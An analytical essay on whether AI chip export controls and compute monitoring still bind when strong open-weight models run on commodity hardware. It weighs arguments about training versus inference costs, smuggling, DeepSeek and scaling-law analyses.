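# Compute governance when strong AI models run on commodity CPUs and unified memory

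## How control over chips became a way to govern AI

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. "Compute" means processing power, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Most such measures target datacentre accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built for AI work in large datacentres, with very fast memory and fast links to other chips.

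The people who designed this policy reasoned that strong AI needs many of these chips in one place. Companies still need them to make a leading model, but running a model increasingly does not require them. By late 2026, people run freely downloadable models with hundreds of billions of parameters on desktop computers with large unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. The effect on the policy depends on the difference between making a model and running one.

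### What it takes to make a model, and to run it

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. A model described as having 750 billion parameters has roughly that many weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight.

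Training sets a model's weights. The training program has the network predict the next token in a text (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this across an enormous body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that this first stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A later and smaller stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses.

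Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer passes a question through them to produce an answer one token at a time.

Training a large model takes far more computation than using it to answer a question. Producing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand-token answer. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it could do the arithmetic for that answer in about a fifth of a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations equals 500 billion such answers. Training takes so much more because the developer repeats the calculation for trillions of tokens, and each time must also work backwards through the network to find the corrections to the weights. Real inference is slower than this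 estimate because the computer must also hold the weights in memory and keep reading them, which usually limits the speed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renting enough computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. That minimum is cautious, because the inputs in the paper's footnote (an H100 at 30 per cent of peak speed, rented for about $5.60 an hour) imply a cost of $100 million for 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated size of GPT-4's training run, and so about $500 million for 10²⁶. The paper suggests that running a single copy of a finished model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips".

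### Why chips, when data and code matter too

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere, gave the fullest account of compute governance. A government could try to influence AI through data, algorithms, compute, or the skilled people who combine them. They argue that compute is the best target because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

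Large AI computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields. Satellites can find most of them, though a determined state could build one underground, and satellite images do not show what the computers inside are doing.

Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip busy with one customer's work is unavailable to the next. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold once somebody publishes them, because people can copy them exactly at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

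Compute can also be measured, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, but can't do the same for a research team's talent.

Finally, it comes from a concentrated supply chain. At the time of the paper, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for datacentre graphics processors. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls those suppliers controls the stages that follow. Sastry and colleagues score every ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties.

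| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The "medium" rating in the last column for the excludability of a trained model seems to average two very different situations. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a customer immediately, but once it publishes them, nobody can cut off anyone's access. Sastry and colleagues recognize this in an appendix that compares AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can track uranium, and knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one. Published weights have no equivalent in the nuclear case, because they let a person with moderate skill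 skip training, the step that needed scarce chips.

Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to leave consumer hardware alone. They estimate that datacentre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government can control them closely without inspecting anyone's laptop. This protects privacy, which accounts for much of the scheme's political appeal. But the scheme also deliberately leaves out whatever people can do on ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues expect that share to grow, and want society to use the computing it can govern to build defences against the rest.

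### Seeing, denying, enforcing

Policymakers have given compute policy three separate jobs, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing strong AI. Governments can require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing, or require developers to report large training runs. Several researchers want a registry that follows each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens to the bookkeeping that inspectors do for nuclear material. The most ambitious version would support a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that their use was harmless, they could be confident that no one was secretly building a dangerous system,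 though it cautions that the kinds of hardware useful for AI might change.

Allocation includes subsidies and public computing centres as well as denial of access, but the export controls have made denial its best-known form. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proponents of the controls want to deny rivals an AI ecosystem, meaning the gains that an entire economy draws from using AI widely. The paper also argues that export controls are unlikely to prevent a rival from using frontier AI as a weapon. The two aims involve very different amounts of computing, so a control could serve one but not the other.

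Enforcement means making developers follow rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer who refuses a safety audit. Engineers could also build rules into the chip, so that it stops working without a valid licence or cannot connect to too many others. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations and its traffic with other chips, which such designs could build on. However, Sastry and colleagues called the idea highly speculative, and BlueDot, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI, notes that nobody has tested these mechanisms at scale.

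These controls depend on AI running in a datacentre, or at least on a chip built for one. A model running on a desktop computer leaves no record with a cloud company and needs no licensed chip.

### When a control binds

Economists call a constraint binding if lifting it would change the outcome. A law that caps the price of bread at ten pounds a loaf is in force but binds nobody in a town where bread costs two. Likewise, a chip control binds an actor if it changes whether they can reach their goal, or how soon, on what scale and at what cost. Fines, inspectors and a long list of forbidden products are evidence that a control is in force, but not that it binds.

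The definition needs an actor and a goal before it gives any answer. A state, a company and a private person get different ones.

Chip controls should hinder a state that wants its own frontier model, and there are signs that they do. Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would need more than six months for a run of that size. A US rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences when overseas datacentres supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to stretch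 from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing completely, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That is a forecast from insiders, and chips are only part of the problem. Moonshot's rival Z.AI is late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model built on an existing one of 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models three or four times as large. For a state that depends on such companies, the controls cause a delay. It is much harder to say how long that delay will be, or whether better engineering can make up for it.

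**A company that wants to serve millions of users** needs many chips because it must produce billions of answers, even though each one takes little computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to serving around a billion users. That works out at one H100 for every 1,100 or 1,200 people. Releasing a model's weights for free doesn't reduce the computing needed to serve it. In July 2026 Moonshot openly released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and within days it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had come close to the limits of its capacity, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). An analyst at the research firm Omdia agreed that Moonshot lacked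 the chips for the surge, but thought the more likely root cause was that the company had failed to foresee it. The episode therefore shows a shortage, but not how much export controls contributed to it. Users of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also ran into limits on its chat service from 15 November, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese laboratories keep growing while computing is short. For companies like these, chip controls limit how many people they can serve.

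A person who wants to run a downloaded model has only one user to serve, and somebody else has already paid for the training. Sastry and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a single copy needs so little computing that authorities would find it extremely difficult to detect which machines are running one, and the machines have become more ordinary since. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined the records of more than 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that the size a model needs for competitive test scores had fallen by as much as ten times in a year. It also simulated the computing that a malicious user would need for a set of harmful campaigns, many of which could run on consumer hardware. Users may also be able to remove the developer's safeguards after downloading a model. An earlier team trained the safety behaviour out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 200 dollars and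 one graphics processor.

The law hardly touches the private user either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes today's compute governance as "a governance of training" and finds that the EU, US and British thresholds contain nothing about inference. Controls still affect private users indirectly, because they can run only the models that somebody has chosen to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a control that slows Moonshot or Z.AI also delays their next model for private users in the US and Europe.

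Do export controls and monitoring aimed at datacentre chips still work when strong open-weight models run on commodity hardware, meaning computers with no datacentre accelerator? One view is that they do, because making a frontier model and serving millions of people still take datacentre chips in quantities that are hard to hide and hard to replace. The opposing view is that they no longer work where it matters, because anyone can copy a strong model's weights and run them on a machine the controls were never meant to cover.

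## The case that datacentre controls still bind

Several of the firmest defenders of chip controls expect China to build strong models anyway. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry, predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but he still wanted to keep the controls. He thinks the contest depends less on the quality of a country's best model than on how many copies of it the country can run.

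### Few chips, few copies

Heim compares AI chips with factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent flagship product, but it can't make many of them, spread its costs over a large volume or try out new lines. Likewise, a country with few chips can gather enough of them for one important training run, since even American companies use only a fraction of their computing to train frontier models. But the shortage limits how many companies can compete, how many experiments they can run, and how many people can use the resulting models.

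He treats each running copy of a model as a "virtual employee". If the United States has about ten times China's computing, it can put about ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics and AI research. The commentary's chart gives the United States a 77 per cent share and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six and a half, but the argument holds at either ratio.

Reducing the computing needed for inference does not by itself weaken this argument. The number of copies a country can run is its total computing divided by the computing each copy needs. If engineers cut the computing per copy to a tenth, both countries can run ten times as many copies, so the ratio between them stays the same. The advantage shrinks only if extra copies stop being useful, and nobody knows where that point lies. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy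 and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million people a month with 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That is 8,000 people per chip, about seven times as many as OpenAI serves on Epoch AI's figures. If the IAPS estimate is right, China already has enough chips to give everyone a chatbot, and the limit matters only for heavier uses, such as AI agents that work for hours.

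Deployed copies of a model also help to make the next one. Heim and Huang estimated in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that AI companies typically devote 60 to 80 per cent of their computing to deployment, and noted that developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, from the same period, adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, do better the longer they think. The amount of computing therefore determines both the number of virtual workers and their skill.

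### What training still takes

According to Heim, training a frontier model took two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands by 2025. He estimated that a Chinese company might need 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and would use more energy and face harder engineering problems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended export controls on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but said that companies spend the savings on smarter models and total spending keeps rising. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips, and said that several American companies would have that many in 2026 or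 2027. His chip forecast looks sound, since OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. Amodei also argued that controls are easier to enforce at this scale, because a smuggling network might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but hardly a hundred billion.

China's own factories have not yet filled the gap. According to a 2026 essay published by the Asia Society, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield, the share of chips that work. The essay also reports that Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.AI, had to cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier number. As with Moonshot's pause, American rules may explain only part of the shortage.

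### The quarrel over DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. The company reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, worth roughly $5.6 million at rental prices. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing more efficiently.

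Defenders of the controls answered that DeepSeek's chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the October 2022 rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit. Nvidia blew tiny fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections, and lightly re-engineered the H100 to make the H800. The government closed the gap only in October 2023, after a year of legal sales. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drawn, but only weak evidence about what a tighter rule would do. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reached the same conclusion.

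DeepSeek's reported training cost was also less surprising than it looked. The Just Security article estimates that better algorithms alone halve training costs every eight months, so a final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. DeepSeek's figure leaves out staff, failed experiments and hardware. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Nvidia H100-generation chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

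*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of improvements in compute efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it takes fewer chips. The "performance effect" gives every developer better performance from the chips it already has. In the paper's model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first. Further improvements later bring that capability within smaller developers' budgets, but by then the largest investor has moved well ahead.

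If a model's capability depends on E × C, where C is the computing spent on training and E is what engineers get out of each operation, then a trick that both developers learn raises E for both and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them. But if E grows by a factor g each year and chip budgets stand still, a developer with k times less effective computing reaches the leader's old level after log k / log g years. The delay grows only with the logarithm of k, so even a very large advantage in chips gives a modest lead in time. Liang said that DeepSeek needed four times the computing to get the same result. At Amodei's guess of fourfold annual gains, that is a delay of one year, and Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. A tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of about 20 months.

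The performance effect also protects only the leader's advantage. If a capability is dangerous at some fixed level, the access effect keeps bringing it within reach of more people, however far ahead the leader is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that supports chip controls, accepted in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that controls meant to deny a particular capability must keep growing in scope, because that capability needs less and less hardware.

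### What the defenders concede

Most defenders of the controls say the purpose is delay. Heim and Huang write that the controls buy time, and CSIS concludes that they can at best slow China's efforts. Amodei does not believe they were meant to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

This account oversimplifies the history. The officials who wrote the 2022 rules expected them to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and Amodei himself hopes for a lead that could become lasting. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, find that the government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow it or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Delay is the aim the evidence best supports, but it is easy to meet because almost any added burden causes some delay.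 Heim's standard is more demanding because analysts can count chips and compare the totals.

The case for datacentre controls doesn't cover private users of a published model. Heim and Huang concede in a footnote that controls have "less impact" on single-user applications, and they expect AI capabilities to spread whatever governments do. They want governments to build defences against harmful uses alongside the controls. The exception matters little to someone worried about China's economic and military weight, since a person with one copy on a desktop computer is no rival to a national economy, but it leaves out the main risk for someone worried that one person might use a model to help make a weapon.

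Published weights also complicate the count of virtual employees. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that adoption is the race that matters. It considers DeepSeek's V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters in its larger version, well placed to win users because it costs at most a quarter as much as its American competitors. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, foreign users supply the chips, so the model can spread much further than China's own computing capacity would allow. That gives China influence, but most of the economic benefit goes to whoever runs the copies, which is closer to Heim's point.

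### Do leaks defeat the controls?

Critics also say that smuggled chips still reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure blends two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports of missing chips, and the other on the number of grey-market sellers in China and the size of their deals. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS itself, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), judged that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the American effort.

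Chinese companies can also get around the controls without smuggling. Heim reports that TSMC made about three million chip dies, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s, for a Huawei proxy company it had not checked properly. Chinese companies can also rent controlled chips in other countries, which Tang and Tran call "a path of least resistance". Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented computing. The November 2026 rule now restricts such renting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), but Chinese developers had relied on renting for some time.

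The US government has opened the third route itself. It blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China and well suited to running models, in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December, as David Feith recounted in testimony published by the Hudson Institute. IAPS estimates that the licensing rule of January 2026 would let Chinese customers buy about 890,000 H200s, and that this would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so 890,000 of them would add only about half to the stock that Epoch AI's figures imply. The 250 per cent figure seems to be relative to the computing power that China would otherwise add in 2026. Either way, the estimate suggests that the ban had been keeping a great deal of computing power out of China.

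Defenders of datacentre controls argue that a leaking control can still bind, and Epoch AI's numbers support them. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's, then China held about 9 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the share would be about 13 per cent.

Smuggling prices also show that the controls bind buyers. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers pay such a premium only when they can't get enough chips legally. CSIS found that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on legal sale. The premium doesn't measure how much less AI China has because of the controls.

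The H200 licences are a harder case for defenders of the controls. On 22 April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing would not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. By then, the American ban was not what kept the chips out. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports on condition that buyers also took Chinese chips, so its refusal was not absolute. Still, at least for that chip, Chinese industrial policy was part of what limited China's computing in early 2026.

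### The facts on which the case depends

CSIS says the success of the controls depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, and it expects both to be exceedingly difficult. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published in early 2025, cites press reports that SMIC had raised the yield on Huawei's AI chips from 20 to 40 per cent within a year, while Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing the machines in Chinese factories. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping he was leading an effort to make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. If the effort comes close to that target, China's supply of chips will grow even if smuggling stops.

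The case also depends on frontier training continuing to require far more chips than anyone can smuggle, rent unnoticed or replace with ordinary computers. The value of AI must also keep rising with the number of copies, well beyond one per office. Limiting the number of copies achieves less as each copy becomes more capable. How capable each copy is depends on how strong downloadable models are and how soon they follow the frontier.

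## The case that cheap inference undoes control by hardware

The case against hardware controls is that a model has to be trained only once. After the developer publishes the weights, a user needs only enough hardware to run a copy, and the amount needed for a model of a given strength keeps falling. On this view, any such model will eventually run on computers that no export rule covers, so the controls only delay access.

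Running a model takes less hardware than training it, which also worries people who want strict controls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so even a developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy survived. Barnett therefore wants governments to act on training, because controlling inference would mean finding and watching even small clusters of chips.

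A bolder version of the case is that large training budgets are losing their advantage. If so, chip controls would become less effective even against states and companies.

### Why a larger budget buys less each year

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work this out for two imaginary developers. Both begin with $1,000 of computing, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every later model too, while the other raises its spending as fast as the largest AI companies have.

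They measure a model's quality by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. The loss of a well-designed training run depends on its computing, C, roughly as follows:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. Only the first term shrinks as C grows, and it shrinks slowly. Ten times the computing removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.7.

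Both developers benefit from general progress. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and that better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Together these multiply a fixed budget's effective computing by 3.92 a year. The big spender also raises its budget 3.57-fold a year, so its effective computing grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference between the two losses is:

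Gap = 1070 · C₀^(−0.155) · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where C₀ is the 10²⁰ operations that both started with. The gap is zero at the start, because the two terms in brackets are equal. It opens as the big spender pulls ahead. Eventually both losses approach the floor, so the gap has to close again. It is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed, which happens at:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 · ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

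These are the values the formula gives over a decade:

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Big spender's budget | Gap in loss | How far the $1,000 model trails the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.17 | 2.9 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

By the tenth year the big spender pays 340,000 times as much, but its lead in loss is smaller than it was after one year. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the result hardly changes if investment stops growing after five years.

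The last column of the table follows from the same growth rates but is less favorable to the small developer. The gap in loss narrows, but the delay keeps growing, because a $1,000 model always needs years of general progress to make up for its smaller budget. Whether small developers effectively catch up therefore depends on whether the gap in loss or the delay matters.

The date of the peak also depends on the exponent, and halving the exponent doubles the time to the peak. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, had an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moves the peak from 3.3 years after the $1,000 frontier model to about nine (Gundlach and colleagues give about ten). They date that model to 2017, so with the newer exponent the big spenders' lead over a $1,000 model has been shrinking since about 2020, while with the older one it is at its widest around now. The newer exponent is better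 supported, because later experiments showed that developers in 2020 were training large models on too little text. But the argument depends on the lead already shrinking, and a modest change in one fitted number removes that conclusion.

### Running a model that somebody else trained

Most private users will never train a model, so Gundlach and colleagues analyze their case separately. They fix the user's budget for running a model at one cent per million tokens and ask how good a model that budget can run.

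By the slowest estimate they found, the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen ninefold a year. They treat this as letting a fixed budget run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Under the scaling law, a model with twice as many weights also needs about twice as much text, so the computing needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size, and a model nine times larger needs 81 times as much. With the 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, the user's model improves as if its training computing had grown about 227-fold in a year, against 14-fold for the frontier.

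The user therefore closes the gap in effective computing by a factor of about 16 a year. Someone who can only run a model a tenth the size of the best one catches up in about 20 months, and someone limited to a thousandth of its size catches up in about five years. The gains then stop, because nobody can run a model better than the best one that exists.

This is the strongest part of the paper for anyone interested in local use, but it depends on several conditions that may not hold. Gundlach and colleagues admit that they count some algorithmic progress twice, though they think the overlap is small. Somebody also has to publish the strong model, or a smaller one that imitates it. And the ninefold fall is in the prices companies charge to run models in datacentres, where one chip can process many customers' requests together. Hardware accounts for only a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor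 of 6.4 comes from software, model design and the way providers run their machines, and a person with one machine gets only some of that.

Their data support the inference model better than the training model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best score among models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens quickly converged with the best score at any price. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or growing. The price comparison is more relevant to who can use a strong model, but it still concerns models that companies serve from datacentres.

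### Is a small gap in loss a small gap in ability?

Buyers care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score on the MMLU test, an older relative of MMLU-Pro. As loss falls, scores barely move at first, then climb steeply, then level off, so the bigger spender's lead grows and then shrinks, much as it does in loss. However, no model in their data scored above 80 per cent, and their curve uses that as its ceiling. Some of the convergence therefore arises because the best models could no longer improve much on the test.

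When a job needs several correct steps in a row, a small difference in accuracy per step compounds, so in the paper's calculation the big spender's lead lasts longer as the number of steps grows. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, the first finishes about 60 per cent of fifty-step jobs and the second about 8 per cent. This matters a great deal for AI agents, which work through long chains of actions, and much less for a chatbot that answers a question.

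Gundlach and colleagues' third check estimates how much human text an ideal judge would need to see to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts the text better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. They stress that this number rises as the gap shrinks, but it is only 13 when the gap is widest and about 30, roughly one long sentence, after ten years. Real readers would need far more text, but two models that such a judge can tell apart within a sentence are hardly equivalent.

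The deeper doubt is whether the scaling law applies to the way models are now trained. The law describes a model that learns to imitate a fixed body of human writing, where the gains shrink because there is only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success, has no such limit, and neither does training on text generated by other models. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds in these cases. They also point to competitive settings such as games, where a player with exponentially growing computing might keep pulling ahead, at least until play is nearly perfect. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their reasoning models, so the doubt applies to many of the most advanced models.

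Expensive reinforcement learning weakens the argument about cheap inference less than the argument about cheap training. A model's weights contain whatever it learned through reinforcement learning, so a user who downloads them gets all of it. If the largest developers pull ahead through training nobody else can afford, a small developer with its own $1,000 model falls behind, but a private user can keep up as long as somebody publishes a comparable model.

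### Cheaper computing also lifts the leader

Heim defends chip controls by counting how many copies of a model can run, but he earlier reached a different conclusion about cheaper computing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, written with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, the access effect helps smaller developers catch up, while the performance effect lets the leader advance further.

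They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training and f improves every year. As f improves, a given level of performance costs less to reach, and a given training budget buys better performance.

*Meek Models* describes what Pilz, Heim and Brown call a performance ceiling, or diminishing returns steep enough to act like one. Near a ceiling, the leader gains little from better efficiency while others continue to catch up. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now achieves almost nothing. But Pilz, Heim and Brown expected most AI applications to be far from a ceiling, and noted that the largest investors had been increasing their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

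The two papers agree about the mechanism but disagree about the shape of f. The disagreement matters most where people compete. In trading or litigation, the slightly better model may take most of the reward, so even a tiny lead in loss can be valuable. For a fixed task, such as drafting a contract or explaining a laboratory procedure, a user whose model already does the job well loses little by being behind the frontier.

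Both papers conclude that large developers are also the first to have dangerous capabilities, which later spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown see the interval as time to prepare defences, and suggest using the leader's better models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They concede that this may not work in biology, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Gundlach and colleagues call the interval a "governance window", and warn that it also lets a small group accumulate power.

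Pilz, Heim and Brown add that a large developer can cut this interval short by releasing its weights, a step it can't reverse.

### From the laboratory to policy

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, turned these trends into a general argument against relying on chips. Existing policy, in Kembery's account, assumes a "Big Compute" world in which strong models need huge, visible and expensive datacentres. That gives regulators a few large companies to watch, an early warning of which models might be dangerous, and physical objects to inspect. Kembery expects a "Proliferation" world to grow up beside it along five routes, with the acronym SHADOW:

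- small models that do what only large ones once could
- hidden models that nobody reports or licenses
- augmented models, which people improve after the original training
- decentralised processes, which spread the work over many scattered machines
- open-weight models

Each route weakens one of the conditions that made controlling AI through chips attractive. The routes also reinforce one another, since small models are easier to hide and open models are easier to augment.

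Kembery extends a CNAS projection that the cost of training a model to a given level falls a thousandfold in five years. On that basis, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. The projection implies a fall of about fourfold a year, close to the 3.92 in *Meek Models* and to Amodei's guess. Barnett reports a far wider range of estimates for algorithms alone, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A consumer graphics card with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second, running at 30 per cent of that speed, performs about 10²¹ operations in a year. Shrinking a training run the size of Grok 4's to fit would take about twelve years at the slow end of Barnett's range and a little over three at the fast end, assuming the card had enough memory. Barnett thinks that control through computing would probably become infeasible if one such card could train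 a catastrophically dangerous model. Kembery accepts, though, that progress on small models might run into limits nobody has yet found.

Lee Alexander's *The Efficiency Shock in AI Governance* (2026) focuses on open-weight models. In Ansari's summary, it argues that these models make control through chokepoints partly obsolete because people no longer have to run them through a handful of cloud companies. Ansari's own survey supports this. Cloud platforms could use ten of the twenty mechanisms it examines as main tools of control, including identity checks, usage limits and cutting off customers. None of the ten works on a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

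Some commentators go further than Alexander's "partly". A 2026 essay on Lawfare argues that three years of chip restrictions failed to open a durable gap with China, and that the gap narrowed. It cites the rise of Chinese open-weight models from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But the narrowing doesn't show how wide the gap would have been without the controls, and Heim expected it to narrow anyway. The OpenRouter figure shows that people like Chinese models, which is a problem for a policy of American dominance. But it counts requests that companies answer on their own servers, so those users still depend on datacentre chips.

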